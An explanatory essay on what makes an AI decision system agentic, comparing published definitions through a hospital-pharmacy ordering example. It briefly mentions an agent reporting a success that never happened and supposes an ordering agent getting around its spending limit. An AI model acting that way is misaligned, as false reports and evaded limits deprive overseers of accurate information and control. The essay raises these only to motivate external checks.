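# What makes an AI decision system agentic: definitions, criteria and the difficulty of meeting them

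## What is an AI decision system, and how does it act?

An AI decision system is software that selects actions, or recommends them for people to carry out, in a setting where the choice has consequences. Such actions include approving a loan, scheduling a repair, ordering a shipment and picking the next experiment to run. People call such a system agentic when it has, to some degree, the properties of an agent, but they disagree about which properties those are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. *Agents and Environments*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent far more broadly as anything that acts in an environment,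 and its examples include a worm, a lamp and a corporation.

### Observation, action and memory

Both definitions fit the same cycle. A system receives information about its surroundings and chooses an action. The action and other events change the surroundings, and the system then receives new information. For example, a hospital pharmacy must keep a certain drug in stock. Each morning its software reads the stock count and the supplier's price, then orders some number of packs, possibly none. Deliveries arrive, the wards use the drug, and the software reads the new count the next morning.

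The state is everything about the world that bears on the decision. Here it includes the packs on the shelf and their expiry dates, the orders in transit, the patients who will need the drug next week and the supplier's reserves. The observation is the information about the state that reaches the system, and it is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of how programs learn to make sequences of decisions, gives the example of a robot in a maze. Its camera shows a door, but many places in the maze have a similar door, and each may call for a different move. In the pharmacy, the system sees the same count of 40 packs whether the supplier has a full warehouse or has just closed its factory.

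A second gap lies between the command a system issues and what then happens. *Agents and Environments* gives the example of a program that orders 12 rolls of paper at $2.10. The shop may have run out, or the price may have changed, so only a later observation can show whether the program bought the 12 rolls at that price.

A policy is the mapping from what a system has observed to what it does next. The textbook's example is a household program that buys toilet paper, which is close to the pharmacy's problem. The program buys four dozen rolls if the house has fewer than five dozen and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it buys one dozen if fewer than a dozen remain, and nothing if not. The current observation contains only today's price, so the program has to store something about earlier days. It can keep all 20 prices, or it can keep a running average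 that it moves one-twentieth of the way towards each new price. The running average is easier to program and gives slightly more weight to recent prices. The program's later orders can't depend on anything about the past that it hasn't stored in some form.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, write this arrangement as a pair of equations, given here in slightly shortened form:

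aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

At step t, the policy π takes the current observation o and memory m and returns an action a. The rule μ then combines the old memory, observation and action into the memory for the next step. In the household example, o is today's price and stock, m is the running average and a is the number of rolls to order.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that scores an action taken in a given state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over time. A sensible reward for the pharmacy is hard to define. An order that is too small can lead to emergency purchases, substitute treatments and interrupted work, while one that is too large ties up money and storage space in stock that may expire. *A Service-Constrained Two-Stage Stochastic Programming Framework for Hospital Pharmacy Medication Supply* adds that administrative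 cost data rarely capture the full clinical harm of a missing drug, so a penalty expressed only in money may be too low.

The choice of reward can determine whether a change counts as an improvement. *Comparative performance of multiple predictive models constructed for budesonide nebulized formulation requirements*, a study of demand for an inhaled medicine, cites earlier work in which a system adjusted its ordering thresholds to forecasts and to swings in demand. Days without stock fell by 81.5% and ordering work by 71.6%, but inventory exposure, roughly the stock at risk of going unused, rose by 118.9%. This would be a success for a hospital that fears shortages, but perhaps not for one with a small storeroom and a drug that expires quickly.

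The policy can also change. Murphy separates the agent's internal state, which changes at every step, from the parameters of its policy, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns information into action. A learning algorithm may update those parameters as well, but more slowly. For example, a pharmacy program changes its internal state when it records today's delivery, and changes its policy when it revises the rule that turns delivery records into orders. After revising the rule, it will act differently the next time it meets the same situation.

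### Language models, weights and harnesses

Many systems that people now call agentic are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in response. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works. Software first converts the input into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it, and software turns these back into text.

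The model's output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Large models have billions of them. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The weights don't change in ordinary use. A model answering a pharmacy's thousandth question has the same weights as it had for the first, and nothing from the earlier 999 affects the answer unless other software puts it into the input.

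A bare model therefore cannot place an order and has no record of earlier calls. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats it as becoming an agent only once other software supplies at least a memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools that act on the environment. This software is usually called the harness, although usage varies and some writers reserve "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble beforehand. In the broad sense, a harness supplies the tools, memory and permissions and runs the loop in which the model acts.

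Bolin sets out that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details a call to it must contain. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. The main product may well be the changed files on the user's computer, with the final message only marking the end of the work.

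The two equations apply here as well. The latest tool result is the observation, the model computes most of π, and the accumulating prompt serves as memory. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, which limits this memory. When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve the essentials. This replacement is an application of μ, and a detail lost in it, such as a supplier's warning about a late delivery, no longer influences later choices unless the harness has kept it somewhere else.

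The opening prompt in Codex describes which folders the model may write to and when it should ask the user before running a command, but a description in a prompt works only if the model complies. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) therefore makes control a separate condition, alongside the loop, tools and context management. This condition requires at least one limit or check that holds whether or not the model obeys its instructions. He is particularly concerned with an agent that meets an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. In a pharmacy, ordinary code could reject any order above a spending limit and compare the model's report of a purchase with the supplier's confirmation. De Macedo also removes the other conditions one at a time. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without tools, the model can't inspect or change anything beyond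 its own input.

### Four systems for one pharmacy

The simplest way to automate the pharmacy is a reorder script, which places an order whenever stock falls to a fixed level. Hospitals already use such rules. *Pharmaceutical supply chain specifics and inventory solutions for a hospital case* describes an automated system with two set levels, one that triggers an order and one that the order refills the stock to. *Streamlining and improving controlled drug dispensary workload in a London teaching hospital* describes how a project lead set such levels from 90 days of records of doses given on each ward. The lead worked out the average daily use of each drug and multiplied it by seven for the target stock, by four for the reorder level and by two for a critical level that governs weekend orders. A drug that a ward uses ten times a day would have levels of 70, 40 and 20 doses before rounding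 to whole packs. The four-day reorder level was meant to cover weekends and bank holidays. Once staff have entered the levels, the cabinets order without a prompt from anyone, and the orders have real effects. If demand doubles, the levels stay the same until a person recalculates them.

The stock chatbot is a language model that can read the pharmacy's records but not change them. When a pharmacist asks how long the morphine will last, it replies that the supply will run out on Thursday at the current rate of use. It may handle questions that the script's designers never considered, such as whether a newly opened ward changes the estimate. But it cannot place the order, and if the pharmacist buys more because of the answer, the purchase is the pharmacist's act.

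The ordering agent is a similar model in a harness with tools that read the stock records, query suppliers and place orders. Its instruction might be to prevent shortages while staying within budget. Suppose it finds that 38 packs are in stock and ten are used each day. The first supplier has none. The second can deliver 50 packs in six days, but the stock would run out before then. The third can send 30 tomorrow at a higher price, so the agent orders from both. The second supplier then confirms only 30 of the 50 packs, and the agent starts looking for the other 20 elsewhere. The model chose each step based on the last result, rather than following a sequence written in advance.

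The learning agent is the same system, except that it also revises its methods in response to the results of its earlier orders. If the second supplier regularly promises six days and takes nine, an ordering agent that relies on the quoted date will misjudge the delivery time every month. The learning agent compares promised dates with actual ones and begins to allow three extra days. Its developers might build that revision into the weights through further training. Alternatively, the harness might store a written lesson and put it into every later prompt. This resembles what Ali and colleagues call reflection, in which an agent reviews its own course of action and changes its behaviour through feedback in words. A stored lesson blurs the line between memory and policy, because it leaves the weights unchanged but alters every future order, much as a new policy would.

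### Three stricter criteria

The ordering agent already meets some published descriptions of agentic AI. IEEE's *Agentic AI*, for example, defines the category by planning, tool use and memory. Three further criteria, from separate strands of research, set a higher standard.

One requirement is to reason over an extended horizon, weighing consequences well beyond the system's next step. For example, a supplier may offer a hospital pharmacy a large discount on a year's supply of a drug that expires in eight months. Buying it lowers this week's cost per pack, but whether it saves money depends on how much the wards will use before the drug expires and what else the pharmacy could have done with the money and shelf space.

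Another is calibrated uncertainty, meaning the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the agent gives deliveries a 90% chance of arriving by Friday, about nine in ten should arrive by then. If the hospital has needed a drug only twice in the past year, its records contain too little data for a confident forecast, and the agent should report a wide range or pass the decision to a pharmacist.

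The remaining criterion is learning from deployed outcomes, meaning what happened in the real setting after the system's decisions were carried out. For example, when a drug runs out despite a recent order, the agent should use the evidence to work out whether the order was too small, the supplier was late or demand jumped, and then order differently.

An ordering agent that plans badly, overstates its confidence and repeats last month's mistake still chooses actions and carries them out. This is a reason to treat the three criteria as marks of a good agent rather than conditions for being an agent. De Macedo's definition supports this view because it expressly does not require a harness to provide learning. But the reorder script also observes and acts, so a definition of "agentic" that excludes it must require something more. It remains disputed whether the three criteria define agency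 or only good agency.

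## How do published definitions of "agentic" differ?

Researchers were already disagreeing about what makes something an agent in the 1990s, before language models, when they used the word mostly for robots and for programs that searched the internet or sorted email. In *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They thought useful work could go on without an agreed answer, but worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

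### Why a thermostat can be an agent

Russell and Norvig (1995) gave the broadest of the well-known definitions in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. A thermostat fits because its thermometer is a sensor and its heating switch is an effector. The definition sets no conditions on what connects sensors to effectors, so a single fixed rule is enough.

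Their own examples are even simpler. They include a calculator's square-root function, which perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number, and a clock, which perceives nothing and which they call a degenerate agent. On this definition all four of the pharmacy systems are agents, including the stock chatbot, because it receives typed words and displays others. Russell and Norvig did not see this breadth as a fault, since they meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds that someone could describe a calculator as choosing to display "4" after the keys "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

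Russell and Norvig ask more of a good agent. An ideal rational agent takes the action it can expect to score best on an outside measure of success, given everything it has perceived and the knowledge its designers built in. They also want an intelligent agent to have autonomy, meaning that its own experience determines what it does. As they note, other people use "autonomous" for a machine that runs without immediate human control. The reorder script is autonomous only in that other sense, since no number of late deliveries will change its rule. Russell and Norvig's example of such rigidity is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle carries on and mimes the plugging.

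Wooldridge and Jennings listed four properties for what they called the weak notion of agency. An agent works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy). It perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes (reactivity). It takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness), and it communicates with other agents, possibly including people (social ability). A thermostat has at most the first two. The ordering agent has all four. When a supplier confirms only 30 of 50 packs, the agent queries other suppliers without a new instruction.

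Wooldridge's later chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent more loosely, as a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. He counts a thermostat as an agent, even though the room may stay cold because someone has left a door open. He requires reactivity, initiative and social ability only of *intelligent* agents, and he thinks the hard part is balancing reactivity with initiative. A pharmacy system that only follows its plan will keep buying a drug after the ward that used it has closed, while one that only reacts may switch suppliers at every price change and never secure an order. He also notes that learning from experience is vital in some applications and undesirable in others.

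Some researchers wanted a stronger notion, in which an agent is a system that people design or explain in terms they normally use for humans, such as belief and intention. But people could explain almost anything this way. Wooldridge and Jennings cite Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one could describe as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes someone wants it to. The description is consistent but pointless, because the mechanism is easier to describe directly. They therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs such terms. A thermostat fails that test, and a much more complicated machine might fail it too once engineers understood it well enough, so on this view, agency depends partly on the observer.

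Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A designer may have built in the agenda. They gave a payroll program as a counterexample, because its output doesn't normally affect its later input and it runs once, then stops until someone calls it again.

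The thermostat passes every part of this test, as Franklin and Graesser admit. It runs continuously, has a target temperature, and warms the room, which changes the temperature it reads next. The reorder script passes for similar reasons, because its orders raise the stock count it reads on later mornings. The stock chatbot fails because their definition requires an agent to work without anyone supplying its input or interpreting and using its output.

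Franklin and Graesser thought the resulting class was too large to be useful and proposed narrowing it with further properties. One of these optional properties is learning, which they define as changing behaviour based on previous experience. They also describe a 1991 scheme by the researcher Brustoloni, which distinguishes agents that only regulate something, agents that plan, and "adaptive" agents that plan and learn. Planning and learning are close to two of the three strict criteria, so the pairing is at least 35 years old, but Brustoloni used it to mark one kind of agent, not agents in general.

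Franklin and Graesser reviewed about ten rival definitions and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. Brustoloni's definition required action in the real world, which rules out all software. IBM, which had software assistants in mind, required an agent to act on behalf of a user or another program.

### From a dividing line to a scale

Many newer definitions give up the search for a line and measure a degree instead. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

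- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long time horizon.

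Chan and colleagues use a literature review to show how one system can be more agentic than another. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the relevant papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system can do all of this when given only the topic. Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harms from such systems. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their software does, but they still hold people responsible for the harm.

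The reorder script scores high on directness of impact but low on underspecification and planning. The stock chatbot can handle questions nobody foresaw, but a pharmacist has to act on its answer before anything is ordered. The ordering agent scores well above both. The learning agent scores about the same as the ordering agent, because none of the four characteristics concerns learning from results.

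Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy. They conclude that many factory robots are autonomous but do not have agency, because the robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. This is hard to reconcile with their view that agency is a matter of degree, which implies that the robots should have a little. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopts their four characteristics and describes them as the agentic properties from which new risks arise.

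*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) defines "agenticness" as the extent to which a system, with little direct supervision, can adapt to circumstances and reach difficult goals in complicated settings. It divides agenticness into four components. Goal complexity depends on how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Environmental complexity depends on factors such as the length of time and the number of domains, parties and tools involved. A program that plays any board game expertly has greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is the ability to handle novel or unexpected circumstances, which human customer-service staff do better than rule-based software. Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention,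 as when a car drives itself under certain conditions.

This scale can rank systems differently from the one by Chan and colleagues. Shavit and colleagues credit a system that answers questions about law and programming with more goal complexity than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects, even if neither system changes anything outside the conversation. Chan and colleagues do not count this kind of breadth, or adaptability. They treat long-term planning as a separate characteristic, while Shavit and colleagues mention long time horizons only as one thing that can make an environment complex. Neither group gives weights for combining the components or a score above which a system becomes agentic, so their scales are more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for deciding whether a given system is agentic.

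*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) also proposes to measure agenticness, but includes learning and adaptation among its characteristics, along with temporal coherence, goal-directed behaviour, autonomy and interaction with the environment. By these criteria, the learning agent would rank as more agentic than the ordering agent.

### One agent or several?

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), a February working paper, identifies the features that existing definitions cite most often and matches them to the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, the comparison covered 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, which were typically actions, and most definitions also included autonomy. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness were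 frequent but not universal. Many sources only implied inference, the step from input to output, and just four mentioned data or input. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI: what are we talking about?*, an article for the French data protection authority CNIL, counts around ten definitions in the OECD paper, so some of the 18 sources may not have supplied a separate one.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has no element for how far ahead a system plans or how well it judges its own knowledge, so the tally can't show how many of the 18 sources required either.

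The paper separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a short summary of the paper, describes AI agents as partly autonomous systems that perceive and act on their environment, use tools to pursue particular goals and adjust when their inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. PPC Land reports that the paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. Under that distinction, a thermostat isn't agentic because it can operate independently but can't reason about goals.

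Under this terminology, the pharmacy's ordering agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI. If its developers divided the work among one model that forecasts demand, another that queries suppliers and a third that places orders, the system would be closer to agentic AI, even if the hospital received the same packs. Having several agents is not enough on its own, because the OECD also expects agentic AI to operate for long periods in open-ended environments.

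Inria (2026), the French research institute, likewise lists coordinated work by several agents as a main characteristic shared by the definitions it reviews. The institutions that Darous compares define the term less consistently. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for the coordination of multiple agents. Spain's data protection authority speaks of "one or more agents", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office applies the term to language models that developers have integrated with other tools. The French advisory body CIANum does not distinguish an AI agent from agentic AI.

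In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject the multi-agent requirement. They argue that a single language model is highly agentic once it works in a loop and can write to a live database, whereas several models that only exchange messages may have very limited agency in the real world. The potential for harm depends on the tools and permissions. The pharmacy example supports their view, since a mistaken order for 5,000 packs does the same damage whether one model or five placed it. The older term "multi-agent system" already covers coordination between agents, which may well bring problems of its own.

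### Definitions in law and industry

In a survey dated March 2026, Osmond and Jego examined how eleven legal, policy and industry frameworks treat agentic AI. They found no legal definition that is both binding and widely adopted. Four of the eleven define only AI in general and have no separate category for agents: the EU's AI Act, the G7 and OECD principles, the US standards institute NIST's risk framework and the 2020 edition of Singapore's governance framework. Others are more specific. Guidance from New Zealand's business ministry describes a system that performs tasks for a user or another system by designing its own workflow and using available tools. The government of New South Wales defines an AI agent as software that, among other things, "adapts continuously through learning". The Bank of Singapore promises continuous improvement through memory and learning.

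The survey finds four recurring errors, including the multi-agent requirement and the use of human terms to describe software. Osmond and Jego object that a language model predicts tokens and does not "reason" or "decide", and that such words draw regulators' attention to its supposed judgement instead of to permissions and code. A definition can avoid this problem by describing behaviour, as Chan and colleagues do when they write that a system acts "as if" it had an objective. Osmond and Jego's own definition includes perceiving context and planning, so they too found some of this vocabulary hard to avoid.

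Osmond and Jego also deny that autonomy comes in degrees, so they disagree with both Chan and Shavit. They say a model becomes agentic when developers place it in a loop with tools, like the one in Codex. Removing human checks from a chatbot doesn't produce that loop. The structural difference is real, but systems that have the loop also differ in how much they can do without approval. One ordering agent might be allowed to spend $50 and another $50,000. Osmond and Jego themselves call some systems "highly agentic", so it seems a definition can include both a threshold and a scale.

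Their remaining objection is that what the New South Wales guidance and the Bank of Singapore call learning is software adding stored text to the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. They are right about the usual mechanism. But the learning agent's stored lesson about a slow supplier still changes its behaviour based on experience, which is all that Franklin and Graesser meant by learning, whether or not the new behaviour is better.

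Osmond and Jego drew up their own definition from the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. They define an agentic system as one that pursues defined goals by planning and carrying out actions in several steps, using tools, external systems and other agents. It needs minimal human intervention once someone has set the objectives, adapts to human feedback and operates within its instructions and guardrails. Read literally, the last condition would exclude an ordering agent that found a way around its spending limit, even though a regulator would most want the term to apply in such a case.

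*Lost in Definition*, a brief from the US think tank CSIS, recommends that defence agencies classify agentic systems by their place in a workflow and the authority people delegate to them, and give less weight to narrow technical benchmarks.

### The three criteria in these definitions

Definitions often mention time, but they usually refer to how long a system operates rather than how far ahead it looks. A thermostat, for example, can run for 20 years while responding only to the current temperature. Franklin and Graesser's phrase "over time" requires only continuous operation. Shavit and colleagues require somewhat more, that an agentic system's actions keep contributing to its goals over an extended period. Only Chan and colleagues list long-term planning as a separate characteristic.

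Definitions also often use "adaptation" to mean something weaker than learning from the outcomes of deployed decisions. An ordering agent that switches suppliers when the first has no stock is adapting to changed circumstances, but it may retain nothing for next month. Under the New South Wales guidance, an agent should go further by remembering its actions and decisions and improving over time, but the guidance doesn't specify that it must learn from the results of those decisions. Osmond and Jego's definition names human feedback as the source of learning, but a pharmacist could give that feedback before any of the order arrived.

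None of the definitions requires calibration. Russell and Norvig come closest, because their ideal agent can't choose the action with the best expected result without estimating how likely each result is. They also consider it irrational to cross a busy road without looking, so the agent must notice when it lacks information and get it. Shavit and colleagues ask for reliability, but a reliable system can still be overconfident, for example if it succeeds 95 times in 100 but reports complete certainty every time.

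No definition in the table below requires all three criteria.

| Definition | Extended horizon | Calibrated uncertainty | Learning from deployed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: any agent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Russell and Norvig: ideal rational agent with autonomy | Partial: the measure of success should cover the long run | Partial: acts on expected results, with no test of its estimates | Partial: its own experience should shape its behaviour |
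| Wooldridge and Jennings: weak notion | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Partial: acts "over time", with no need to plan | Absent | Optional |
| Chan and colleagues | Present: long-term planning increases agency | Absent | Absent |
| Shavit and colleagues | Partial: pursues goals over an extended period | Absent | Partial: copes with novel circumstances |
| *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* | Partial: temporal coherence | Absent from its list | Partial: learning and adaptation, from any source |
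| OECD: AI agents | Absent | Absent | Partial: adapts to changing inputs and contexts |
| OECD: agentic AI | Partial: operates over extended periods | Absent | Absent |
| New South Wales guidance, as quoted by Osmond and Jego | Absent | Absent | Partial: learns continuously, from any source |
| Osmond and Jego: their own definition | Partial: actions in several steps | Absent | Partial: adapts to human feedback |

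## What separates an agentic decision system from a chatbot or a simple autonomous program?

Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about stock, an agent that orders stock can place orders. A reorder script can place orders too, but unlike the agent and the chatbot, it can't handle anything its programmers didn't foresee. A test that separates the agent from the chatbot may therefore fail to separate it from the script, so each distinction needs its own test.

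### Changing something outside the conversation

Ali and colleagues, who evaluated agent platforms for a global bank, use the bank's own definition. An agentic system achieves goals for a user or another system by working out and carrying out, on its own, a sequence of actions that invoke other systems and change their state. In their view, the change of state is what separates agentic AI from conversational assistants. It also makes agentic AI riskier, because a mistake can spread into records, workflows and later decisions. They write the effect of a tool action as:

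sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The next state s is drawn from a distribution T that depends on the present state and the action a. If the ordering agent orders 50 packs, a full shelf next week becomes more likely. The chatbot's action is a piece of text, which changes the odds of a full shelf only if a pharmacist reads it and acts on it.

A system can have tools and still fail this test. The stock chatbot has a tool for reading the pharmacy's records, but reading them doesn't change them. A system can also have a lot of influence and fail. A chatbot that persuades a pharmacist to buy 500 packs has a larger effect than a system that orders five itself, but the chatbot fails because the pharmacist could have refused.

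The reorder script also passes, since its orders change the stock. The bank's definition excludes the script by requiring a system to work out the sequence of actions itself.

### Who chooses the next step

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, defines this second requirement precisely. It distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the order in which models and tools run, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so a workflow can be agentic in its terms without being an agent.

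In a pharmacy workflow, code might read the stock count each morning and send it to a model, which forecasts the week's demand. The code then checks that the forecast is plausible and orders from the cheapest supplier. The model influences the size of the order, but it can't choose to message a ward to find out why demand has jumped. If the supplier confirms only 30 of 50 packs and the code has no branch for that case, the pharmacy stays 20 packs short.

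Anthropic describes five common workflow patterns. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous one. In routing, a model sorts incoming cases and code sends each kind to its own procedure. In parallelisation, several model calls run at once and code combines the results. In the evaluator-optimiser pattern, one call drafts an answer and another criticises it, in a loop. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model decides at run time how to split a task and hands the parts to other models. This last pattern is hard to distinguish from an agent because the model chooses much of the work. Anthropic still lists it as a workflow, presumably because the cycle of splitting, delegating and combining is fixed.

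An agent in the guide's sense typically runs a loop like the one in Codex, often with a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic recommends this design for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns of higher costs and compounding errors. It advises developers to start with the simplest design that works. Ali and colleagues similarly recommend the least autonomy that reliably achieves the result. Most of the business deployments they observed were workflows with some agentic steps.

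A system can choose its own steps without changing anything outside itself. For example, a research assistant may run 20 searches, choosing each one based on the last, and then write a report. An invoice-payment workflow moves money, but it follows steps that people set in advance. The bank's definition excludes both systems, while looser definitions include one or the other.

### When a chat assistant becomes an agent

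A system that people use through a chat window can still be an agent. Customer support is one of Anthropic's main examples of a promising use for agents. The user sees an ordinary conversation, but the system can look up past orders, issue a refund and update a ticket. The stock chatbot would likewise become an ordering agent if its developers gave it a tool for placing orders, even if the chat window and the model's weights stayed the same. A pharmacist could then type "make sure we have enough morphine for the bank holiday", and the assistant would check the stock, estimate the demand, query two suppliers, place an order and report back.

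An agentic system's tools can be very general. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 the ability to view screenshots, move a cursor and click (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). An assistant with that ability can operate ordinary programs that nobody adapted for it.

Memory lets a system pursue an aim across several conversations, though it doesn't by itself let the system act. If a pharmacist sets a monthly budget on the 1st, the assistant needs to know on the 20th how much is left. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, makes memory one of four parts of an agent, along with a goal, an interface to an environment and a "policy generator", which works out what to do. By this definition, a system is an agent if it keeps context across conversations, pursues its user's objectives through actions it chooses as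 it goes, and adjusts to feedback, so a language model that keeps nothing between calls is not an agent.

A current chat assistant with both tools and memory can therefore count as an agent, although it may not act as one in every conversation. When a user asks it for a synonym, it behaves as a chatbot. If an administrator removes its permission to write to other systems, it can only behave as a chatbot.

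A system that waits for a message can still be an agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, notes that most current agents also start in response to a request, an event or a schedule. He calls deciding whether to act at all the activation problem. His example is a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from a system at work, several messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It has to judge which of these justify an interruption. Ferreira treats this ability as more than the minimum an agent needs. Starting without a request would be a poor test of agency anyway, since the reorder script does so and the ordering agent may need a pharmacist to start it.

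### Executing a policy or generating one

Foster distinguishes agentic systems from simple autonomous programs by whether they generate a policy or only execute one. His main example is an operator in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. The operator compares the actual state of the system with a desired state and corrects any difference. If there should be five copies of a web service and one crashes, the operator counts four and starts another. It may run for years without supervision, but a developer wrote the rule before any of the crashes happened. The reorder script works the same way, with packs instead of copies.

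Foster puts automated trading systems in the same category because analysts define their strategies. Foster also includes spacecraft that follow mission plans with contingency branches written in advance. An agent, by contrast, receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a course of action that did not exist before someone stated the goal.

Learned policies complicate this distinction. A program trained by reinforcement learning can behave in ways its designers never imagined, even though its policy is fixed once training ends. A language model in use is also a fixed function. If a policy is the complete mapping from what a system has observed to what it does next, then an ordering agent with constant weights and harness also executes a policy that existed before deployment.

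Foster accepts both points but replies that what matters is these agents' ability to put together and revise courses of action using tools and surroundings described in words, and that novel behaviour was never the criterion. They can do this without being given an explicit model of how each action changes the state of the task, or a list of the relevant behaviours in advance. So by a "policy" he seems to mean the plan for the case at hand rather than the complete mapping. The project lead decided in advance what the script should do at 40 packs, whereas the ordering agent's model has to work out on the day what to do when one supplier confirms 30 of 50 packs and another offers only a different vial size.

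He also treats the difference as one of degree, and sets out four stages:

fixed procedure → parameterised policy → planner → open-ended policy generator

Each stage leaves more of the behaviour to be decided at run time. Planners are the difficult case, because they have produced new plans at run time for decades. Foster himself cites Remote Agent, which did so aboard a spacecraft about 25 years ago. He answers that engineers first had to give a planner a formal model of its world. A pharmacy planner could take a list of suppliers, prices, delivery times and demand forecasts and compute a good schedule of orders. If a supplier then writes that it is replacing ampoules with pre-filled syringes, the planner has no variable for the change. A language model can read the message, but it then has to judge, possibly wrongly, whether the wards can use syringes and whether the pharmacy could still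 cancel the order.

The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned from professional games and from playing against itself. Once training ends, a network that maps each board position straight to a move is a parameterised policy, however surprising its moves are. But AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations during the game, working out lines of play that didn't exist before the position arose, which makes it a planner. It isn't an open-ended generator, because the rules of Go specify every legal move and its exact effect. A program that had to discover the rules for itself would come closer, though its designers would still have listed the moves it could make.

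A program that plays Go at a superhuman level is not agentic in Foster's sense, although reinforcement learning researchers routinely call such programs agents. A small network trained to order a single drug would not be agentic either, even if it caused fewer shortages than the language model and cost less. Foster's distinction measures how much people left undecided until run time, and has little to do with how good the resulting decisions are.

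Whether a system is agentic affects how people can check it. Staff can list what the reorder script will do at every stock level from 0 to 70, but they can't list the plans an ordering agent might produce, so they have to test the agent itself. Like de Macedo, Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the model, and he wants the mechanism to be small enough for people to verify.

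### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This test doesn't depend on how the system produces its behaviour. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

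Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The chance of getting the cheese is:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. If someone changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It would also go left if the cheese were still usually on the right but p fell to 0.25, because it would then usually slide the wrong way. A wind-up toy that always rolls right would do as well as the mouse at first, but would keep rolling right after either change.

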